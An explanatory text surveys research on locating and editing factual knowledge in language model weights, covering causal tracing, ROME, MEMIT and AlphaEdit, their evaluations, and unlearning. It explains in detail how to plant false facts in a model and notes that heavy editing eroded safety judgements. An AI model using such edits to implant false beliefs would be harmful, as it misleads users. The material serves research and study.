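These layer-by-layer measurements come from open models, and Llama 3.1 70B is far from the current frontier. In December 2026, Lindsey cited Claude Mythos 5.2's improvement at solving problems without written reasoning as an example of why Anthropic is working on monitors that read activations. Written reasoning may reveal less when more of the work happens inside the model. Better answers alone don't show whether the improvement comes from additional layers, better use of existing ones, or more parallel work across positions, as in the doubling scheme.

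## Editing a fact in the weights of chosen layers

If a model retrieves a fact in particular layers, changing those layers' weights should change the fact it retrieves. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tested this on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They first searched for the activations that matter most when the model recalls a fact, then rewrote a single MLP matrix so that the model gave a different answer.

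### Causal tracing on one prompt

Their search method, causal tracing, compares three runs. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle".
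3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the residual stream at one layer and one position with its saved clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The drop in probability from the first run to the second is the total effect of the corruption. The rise from the second to the third is the indirect effect of the restored activation.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late activations at the last token of the prompt recovered much of this, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer at that point. Meng and colleagues did not expect the second region they found, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the stream there at layer 15 recovered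 8.7 points on average. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make it 6.5 points.)

They then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

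Another test also pointed to the middle MLPs. The researchers restored the stream at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at an early layer then lost its effect, while restoring it at a higher layer worked about as well as before. Early activations therefore help mainly because later MLPs process them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such difference between early and higher layers.

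Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs supply the subject's properties and attention later copies them to the end of the prompt, much as in the three-step account of recall. On average, the decisive position was the last word of the subject's name, but for a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows". The effect appeared only over runs of ten layers, so tracing gave no reason to choose one layer over another. They still edited a single layer because they conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well.

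### The ROME update

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's output matrix, W, as a memory. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that enters W, and the value v = Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues describe each neuron as having its own key and value, but in ROME the key is a pattern across all the layer's neurons, so one fact can involve many of them.

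Editing a fact requires a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new answer. The key is the average of the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. The value is an MLP output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were.

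The update follows from two assumptions. First, W already fits the old keys K to the old values V with the smallest possible squared error, which means

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Second, the new matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while satisfying W′k* = v* exactly. Introducing a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

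W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint W′k* = v* then determines Λ, and the full update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises how strongly the old keys point in each direction. Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### An edit in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two coordinates. In a value, the first coordinate is the score for "Seattle" and the second is the score for "Paris". W is the identity matrix, so each value equals its key, and C is also the identity. We want to change the stored location of the Space Needle, whose key is (1, 0), from Seattle to Paris, so v* is (0, 1).

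The old output is (1, 0), and v* − Wk* is (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives the change to the matrix, so

W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Seattle | (0, 1), Paris |
| Eiffel Tower | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Paris | (0, 1), Paris |
| Pike Place Market | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), Seattle | (0, 1.4), Paris |

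The Eiffel Tower's key is at right angles to the edited key, so its output does not change. The market's key overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so its output shifts by 0.8 times (−1, 1), which is enough to change the answer for the market to Paris as well.

C is meant to limit such side effects. Suppose the text used to estimate it mentions the market 99 times and each tower once. C then becomes [64.36 47.52; 47.52 36.64], and the same formula changes the market's output only to (0.78, 0.62), which still favours Seattle. But the Eiffel Tower's output becomes (1.30, −0.30), so the model now places it in Seattle. The update changes the outputs less for keys that are common in the sample, but more for rare ones. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, so such interference is much easier to avoid, but the choice of text still matters.

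### Measuring a single edit

Meng and colleagues built a dataset of 21,919 false statements, called CounterFact, to test edits. Its three main scores compare the probabilities of the new answer and the true one:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalisation is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
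- Specificity is the share of prompts about related, unedited subjects on which the true answer remains more probable. After the Space Needle edit, for example, other Seattle landmarks should still be in Seattle.

The table gives results for single edits to GPT-2 XL.

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
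| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

Only ROME did well on all three. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, in line with the average traces. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), its default layer in GPT-J, layer 6, also comes from averaged traces, but that doesn't establish whether tracing picks the best layer for a given fact.

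The scores are lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than one other word, not the model's top prediction. They also don't test whether an edit carries over to the reverse direction. Editing "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. For larger numbers, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT, which solves for all the new facts together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of M₁ the values they should produce, the change to one layer's matrix is

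Δ = (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the old keys' matrix multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would move the Space Needle's output halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). With C₀ at a tenth of the identity, it would move the output 91% of the way.

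MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8, where tracing showed that MLPs matter. For each fact, it finds the vector that the residual stream at layer 8 should contain. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Each layer therefore contributes about the same amount, and no single matrix has to change much.

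With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored about 50% on all three, as a model would if it chose between the two words at random. ROME's performance was already declining by 32 edits. Part of MEMIT's advantage comes from inserting all the edits in one batch, but a model in use would need new corrections continually.

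### Protecting other keys by projection

When edits follow one another, each update disturbs the earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Specificity fell steadily and the model lost earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with ROME.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the balance between old and new facts with a restriction. They collect the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. A matrix P projects any proposed change Δ onto those directions, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and

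(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The old keys then produce exactly the old values, however large the edit is. In practice the match is only approximate, because few directions are completely unused. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. A separate penalty discourages changes to earlier edits.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose AlphaEdit protects only the market's key, (0.8, 0.6). The only free direction is then (0.6, −0.8). The Space Needle's key has a component of 0.6 along it, so the edit is possible and the market's stored location does not change. The Eiffel Tower's key is not protected, and its stored location changes to Seattle. If AlphaEdit had to protect the Eiffel Tower's key too, no free direction would remain and it could not change the Space Needle's location.

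Fang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100.

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit clearly performed best, and the model's scores on six general language tasks stayed largely stable through 3,000 edits. But specificity fell by more than 20 points, so the projection did not protect many closely related facts. AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model. In GPT-J, its efficacy after the same 2,000 edits was 99.8%, against 98.6% for MEMIT.

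### What happens after thousands of edits

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the three main scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% in all four models they tested. By 10,000 it had recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3 8B, but not in the other two. They suggest that the free directions may run out at around 5,000 edits, and they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The recovery fits poorly with their explanation, since used-up directions should not become free again.

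Editing also weakened general abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models produced incoherent text even when the three editing scores were excellent. They could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the released code caused this.

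On newer models, AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method's assumption that a change to W affects the stream linearly. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the test gave nearly random results on that model even before editing, so the failure is weak evidence against the method.

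Some of the damage comes from the text that researchers use to estimate the old keys. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, point out that Wikipedia text produces few of the activation patterns that mathematics and code require, so editing methods leave those patterns unprotected, as happened to the Eiffel Tower in the worked example. They instead had each model generate text from a single random token and estimated the keys from that text. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of school mathematics problems with keys from its own text and 10.9% with keys from Wikipedia. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, OLMo-2 solved 48.5% with keys from its pretraining data and 35.2% with keys from Wikipedia, though the edits were somewhat worse with the pretraining keys.

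### Edits under realistic questioning

Single edits also work less well than the usual tests suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used edits to correct a model's wrong answers, then tested the edited model with ordinary question answering. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Two methods that store edits in added components lower this average, with success rates of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME succeeded on 58.5% of questions and MEMIT on 55.2%, and a fine-tuning method did slightly better than both, at 61.1%.

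To find the cause, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions, changing one part of the test at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A judge model marks the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% |
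| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% |

In the usual test, the evaluator supplies the correct tokens so far and asks only for the next one (teacher forcing), so an early mistake can't spoil the rest of the answer. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides failures such as a model repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The last row therefore reflects a different failure from the others, because the model often gave the right name and then spoiled the answer by continuing. Unedited base models can also run on after an answer, so the edit may not be responsible for the whole drop.

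Results were far worse when edits were made one after another. After 1,000 edits, each of the three models answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly with ROME or MEMIT, while the fine-tuning method averaged 40.5%. MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, but stayed below 30%. The six methods tested did not include AlphaEdit.

### Building an MLP that stores facts

ROME's success shows that treating W as a memory is useful for changing single facts. It doesn't explain how an MLP could hold so many. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, approached this by building fact-storing MLPs from a formula, without training. The simplest memory of this kind is a Hebbian memory, which adds up one matrix per fact:

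W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

A query x then returns every stored value, weighted by the overlap between its key and x. The overlaps add noise, and with enough facts the noise drowns the right answer. Garcia and colleagues first pass the keys through a layer of m neurons with random weights A and G:

φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. They then store the facts as v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … in the output matrix. The effect is to weight each value by approximately the square of the overlap. An overlap of 0.8 becomes 0.64, and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so weakly related facts interfere much less.

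The margin of a fact is the amount by which the right value's score exceeds that of a competing value. For F facts whose keys and values are spread evenly in d dimensions, the smallest margin is at least

1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where c is a constant. The number of weights is proportional to md, so the memory needs roughly F log F weights for F facts. No memory with a fixed number of bits per weight can grow more slowly than that, and earlier measurements suggest that trained language models store facts at close to this rate. In tests with equal numbers of facts, an earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as the best version of this one.

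Any positive margin is enough for an MLP to recall a fact when it receives the exact key. Inside a transformer, however, attention delivers a slightly wrong key, and Garcia and colleagues found that recall became reliable only when the margin was well above zero. An MLP can therefore store a fact that the rest of the model can't reliably use.

They also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, provided that the inverse of a matrix summarising the neuron activations corrects for overlaps. That matrix is ROME's C up to a constant factor, so ROME makes the same correction. The proof is an algebraic identity that holds whatever the MLP computes, so it isn't evidence that training stores facts this way. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the group's own summary, accordingly describes the approach as constructive rather than mechanistic interpretability.

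One way to edit facts with this construction is to replace the whole MLP with one built for the revised set of facts. In small transformers that had to recall a stored value for a key surrounded by irrelevant tokens, this method changed 10% of the facts almost perfectly, while earlier methods scored as low as about 30%. It works there because the MLP only has to recall facts. An MLP in a language model also helps to assemble words split into several tokens and shape predictions, so replacing it would remove much more than its facts.

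## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit

ROME and MEMIT edit MLPs in the region where causal tracing finds large average effects, and single edits there usually succeed. This doesn't show that tracing identifies the right place to edit, because edits to other layers might work just as well. It also doesn't show whether tracing a particular fact indicates where to edit that fact.

### Tracing effects and edit success in GPT-J

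In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two measurements fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one separately, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. The tracing effect at a layer is the share of the lost probability that the restoration brings back:

effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

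If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the restoration raises it to 0.5, the effect is 0.5. Many facts had their largest effect in layers 4 to 9 (counting from one), where ROME and MEMIT edit this model, but many others had it in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

The researchers then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one layer at a time. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing indicates where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit there. The correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression over all the edits gave the same picture:

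| Predictor of edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so the layer's explanatory power of 94.7% probably comes mostly from the failure at layer 28. ROME fails there because it changes what an MLP writes at the subject's last token, and after the final MLP no attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Success hardly varied among the other layers, so the tracing effect had little variation to predict.

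However, this ceiling can't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues got similar results with scores for paraphrases and for neighbouring facts, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

They also asked whether the two tasks were simply too different. Tracing restores the true answer on a prompt with a noisy subject, while an edit installs a false answer on a clean prompt. They therefore tried four other editing tasks:

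- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raises it.
- Fact forcing raises the probability of the true answer on a prompt whose subject is noisy, as in tracing.

They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Adding the tracing effect helped most for fact forcing with the version of fine-tuning that edits five layers, where it raised the variance explained by 3.2 percentage points, from 63.4% to 66.6%. Fact forcing differs from amplification only in its noisy input, so the noise seems to explain the link between tracing and editing. However, fact forcing has limited practical use, since few people need a model to recognise a garbled name. Even for this task, editing the same early-to-middle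 layer for every fact worked better than following the individual traces.

The negative result for erasure is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it. But the erasure score measures only how improbable the true answer becomes, so it can't show whether the fact was deleted or the model still stores it but no longer outputs it.

### Why a layer that matters for recall may not be the best one to edit

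Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 each add 1 to the score of "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle". Tracing would locate the fact in those layers. Layer 15 adds nothing to the "Seattle" score, but an edit there could add 5 to the score of "Paris". If later attention heads still read that position, the model outputs "Paris", by 5 to 4. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works by overriding information that other layers have accumulated. In their summary, many layers could store a given fact, and it happens to be stored in some of them.

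They considered this hypothesis surprising because earlier work had found that rearranging a transformer's layers damages it badly. Later findings make the hypothesis more plausible. Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers does little harm, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most other layers. A vector that means "Paris" may therefore work at whichever layer an edit writes it, as long as enough later layers remain to use it.

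A second reason is that tracing restores activations, while editing changes weights. The clean output of an MLP in layer 16 may only transform something that layer 5 retrieved. Restoring that output would then bring back the answer, even though the weights that supply the fact are in layer 5.

An example from GPT-2 XL suggests that edited facts take a different route through the model. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, used the logit lens to follow the answer to "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, a token related to South Africa ("Cape") first entered the lens's top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have become readable at about the same depth as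 the old one. However, this is a single prompt, and the difference may arise partly because ROME's optimised vector writes the answer more strongly than training did.

Friedman and Song's attribution graphs show a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B, where an edit removed the old answer's features without editing the layers that contained them. After they used MEMIT to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the features that disappeared were concentrated at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the model had been preparing to output "Paris". New features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, which were among the layers MEMIT had changed, and in late layers at the end of the prompt.

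This also limits the use of edits to find facts. One feature inside MEMIT's range changed in 12 of 25 edits, most of them about unrelated facts, and had no clear interpretation. It probably reflects the disturbance that any edit causes. Friedman and Song suggest discounting such recurring features. They also filter out small changes, because without a filter 94% of the features in an edited graph counted as new. With the filter, 14% had increased by more than the background level.

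### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers often reason in the opposite direction and conclude that a component encodes a behaviour because editing the component changes that behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness rather than stored facts. It used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

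The study started with an existing method called inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a fixed vector to each one's output. It compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Intervening on the chosen heads improved the answers clearly more, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual reasoning, this would be good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

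But the method computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its vector is likely to be noisy as well, so the intervention may fail because the edit is poor, even if the location is fine. The fair comparison is between the best possible edits at each location. To approximate these, the study trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, while allowing only changes of the form

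change to the stream = (a · o)(W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + …)

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and W₁, W₂ and so on map each head's output into the residual stream. Training adjusts a, which sets the strength of the edit on each input, and the vectors b, which set its direction. Setting b to zero for every head outside the chosen set confines the edit to that set.

With these optimised edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training without the restriction, but random sets of heads were often just as good. The study then optimised edits for 24 single heads picked at random. Five matched the unrestricted model, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

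The edits were less local than they sound, because the strength a · o can depend on every head in the layer. An edit that writes through one head may therefore still use information from the others. The heads chosen by probes also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of given answers and not what the model writes. Neither point restores the original argument. If several unrelated places control a behaviour equally well, success at one of them is no reason to say that the behaviour is located there. The same problem applies to facts, since ROME scores above 96% at almost every layer of GPT-J.

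An experimenter who uses an edit as evidence of location therefore needs a control: an equally well optimised edit somewhere else.

### Individual facts and averages over facts

The trace of a fact also depends on the wording of the prompt. In a few exploratory prompts for GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The trace for the Space Needle also moved between layers 18 and 14. The results tended to fall in the same broad region, but an edit has to change the answer for every wording, so tracing a single prompt doesn't clearly show which layer to change.

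Averaging over many facts removes much of this variation, and averaged traces can match edit success well even when individual traces are useless. Invented numbers for two facts show how:

| | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit success, layer 5 | Edit success, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Fact B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

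On average, layer 5 has both the larger tracing effect and the more successful edits. Within each layer, however, the fact with the larger tracing effect is harder to edit. Hase and colleagues measured this within-layer relationship.

Studies of masked diffusion language models have measured where facts are located. These models attend in both directions, so facts might not appear in the same place as in ordinary models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch, and in Dream, which started from the weights of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5. Both had an early peak in the MLPs at the subject's last token, as ordinary models do, although it was weaker and more spread out. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports an early MLP peak at the subject in both models,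 and a large effect of attention in the first six layers.

Park and Jo then moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through each model and compared its average success at each depth with the average tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where tracing effects fell after the early-middle layers but edits kept working across a much wider range of layers. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream, because two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs, agreed with tracing at 0.90 or above in both models. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect was largest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

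A correlation of 0.98 is therefore compatible with Hase and colleagues' result. It shows that, in one model, the best region to edit for the average fact was also where tracing effects were largest, but not that tracing a particular fact would have helped to edit it.

Even in the right layers, an edit can fail for reasons unrelated to its location. In LLaDA, a diffusion model, edits worked 92% of the time when the new answer was a single token and 27% of the time when it had four. While the model writes a four-token answer, some tokens are filled in and others are still masked, but the usual method optimises the edit only for the state in which all four are masked. When Park and Jo included the partly filled states and kept the edit in the same place, success on four-token answers rose to 73%. They also allowed four times as many optimisation steps, but the extra steps alone raised success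 only to 39%, so most of the improvement came from including the partly filled states.

### One good layer for almost every fact

If the choice of layer matters and a fact's own trace doesn't help with it, one can search directly for the layer where edits work best. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, first asked how much would be gained by choosing a different layer for each fact. Using a corrected version of ROME, they tried every layer for every fact in five datasets, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer.

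A single layer was nearly always enough. On CounterFact, it reached an accuracy of 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 and 100% in Gemma 3, while the best layer for each fact gave 100% in all three. The differences were statistically insignificant in six of the 15 comparisons listed in their results. (The text counts five.) Most of the others were small. The main exception was WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text:

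| WikiBio accuracy | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| One golden layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

Choosing a layer for each fact can never do worse than using one layer for all facts, because it means trying every layer first and keeping the best. The table shows that switching to a better common layer improved results more than choosing a layer for each fact did. It also shows that relying on averaged traces can lead to a distinctly worse layer, a difference that the high scores on CounterFact would hide.

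A golden layer found on one dataset usually worked on another, but it differed between models. Park and Jo also found that the best four layers for editing were 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B but 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B, although both are ordinary models of similar size.

Trying every layer takes a lot of computation, so Datta and colleagues propose estimating the golden layer from gradients. For a sample of facts, their method calculates how strongly a small change at each layer would affect the old answer and the new one, and combines the results across facts. They report that it chooses better layers than causal tracing does and needs less computation. The method locates a good layer to intervene on, which need not be one that contributed to the original answer.

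### Reaching the second lookup in a two-step question

Depth is a more useful guide to where to edit when the order of computation matters. Suppose an edit in layers 4 to 8 gives John Lennon a different spouse. The edit changes the model's answer when the prompt names him. But if the prompt mentions him only as the performer of "Imagine", the model may look up his spouse in a later layer, which the edit did not change, and still answer "Yoko Ono".

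An early edit should be more likely to carry over to a two-step question if it changes the first fact rather than the second. An edit that gives "Imagine" a different performer acts on a name in the prompt, so the early layers can retrieve the new performer and pass that information to later layers.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found evidence of this later lookup. In two-step questions, models tended to retrieve facts about the unstated subject from deeper MLPs than they used for single facts. Zhang and colleagues edit both early and deeper MLPs, and report much better answers to two-step questions about edited facts. But they also use two-step questions to compute the edits, whereas ordinary methods use only direct statements of the fact. The improvement could come from editing at the right depth, from the additional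 prompts or from changing more weights, so it can't all be credited to localisation. A stricter test would keep the prompts and the number of edited layers fixed and vary only the depth.

### Rules that a model stores in several forms

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, provide some of the comparisons needed to separate these causes. They edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. For example, they redefined the geometric mean of a and b as √(a + b). The description was "the square root of the sum of the numbers", and in the worked instance 16 and 9 give 5.

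In causal tracing of GPT-J, the effects of formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those of instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. The gap was similar in two Qwen models but smaller in Llama 3 8B, where the peaks were in layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. Wang and colleagues therefore edited the formula and description together in early layers and the instance separately in middle layers.

They measured rule understanding, which is consistency across the three forms, and instance portability, which is whether the model can apply the new rule to numbers. The ordinary MEMIT baseline edited one form at a time, and its scores are averages over the forms. The other rows of the table edited all three forms of each rule. These are the results for Qwen2-7B:

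| Method | Rule understanding | Instance portability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| All forms, in the same fixed layers | 82.5% | 50.6% |
| All forms, in layers matched to each form | 84.9% | 63.9% |
| The same, with one shared edit for formula and description | 87.6% | 64.6% |

Rule understanding rose by 68 percentage points. Editing every form accounted for 63 of these, and matching the layers to the forms added only about 2. Instance portability rose by about 25 points, 11 from editing every form and 13 from matching the layers. Llama 3 8B followed the same pattern with smaller gains, and matching the layers added 2 points to rule understanding and 5 to instance portability.

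Most of the headline improvement therefore comes from giving the model more information about the new rule, and the benefit of placement appears mainly in applying the rule to numbers. That benefit may arise because the matched layers are where the model computes instances, as tracing suggests. Alternatively, three successive edits to the same weights may partly overwrite one another, and using a second group of layers reduces this interference. Swapping the groups, so that instances went into early layers and formulas into middle ones, would separate these explanations. If the advantage disappeared, the traced location would be responsible.

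### Removing knowledge and hiding it

Edit scores measure a model's outputs after the change. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, and is held to a harder test of whether the knowledge comes back under new prompts or after a little more training. The choice of layer might affect the results of this test even if it makes no difference to edit scores.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing which components to train for this purpose. Some methods select the components whose activations most affect the output. Guo and colleagues instead selected the MLPs that look up facts about a subject, which is the enrichment step in Geva and colleagues' account of recall. Training only these MLPs had fewer side effects, and the changes held up better under other question formats and attempts to relearn the removed facts. The results held in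 several models, both for facts about sports and for CounterFact.

This is better evidence for the value of localisation than most editing results, because it compares ways of choosing components and tests more than the immediate answer. It also suggests why Hase and colleagues' erasure test might have missed a benefit. Suppressing "Seattle" just before the output can lower its probability as much as changing what an early MLP retrieves, but it leaves the retrieved fact in the residual stream, so another prompt could still elicit it. The kind of localisation also matters, since Guo and colleagues' advantage came from identifying a step in the computation, and methods that ranked components by their effect on the output did worse.

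*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalises the difference by dividing the model into a backbone, which computes the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into text. Changing the decoder can make the answer almost impossible to recover from the output, but the amount of information in the hidden states depends only on the backbone. In *Compared to What?* (2026), most unlearning methods appeared to hide knowledge rather than remove it, since the treated models relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never been taught them. However, other diagnostics in the study gave conflicting results about the methods.

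### Connections that predict the effect of steering

Knowing a feature's layer and what activates it may also not be enough to predict the effect of steering with it, which means strengthening or suppressing it while the model runs. In a preliminary note from May 2026, Anthropic describes two cross-layer transcoder features that fire on the word "green", promote words related to green, and sit in similar middle layers. On a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

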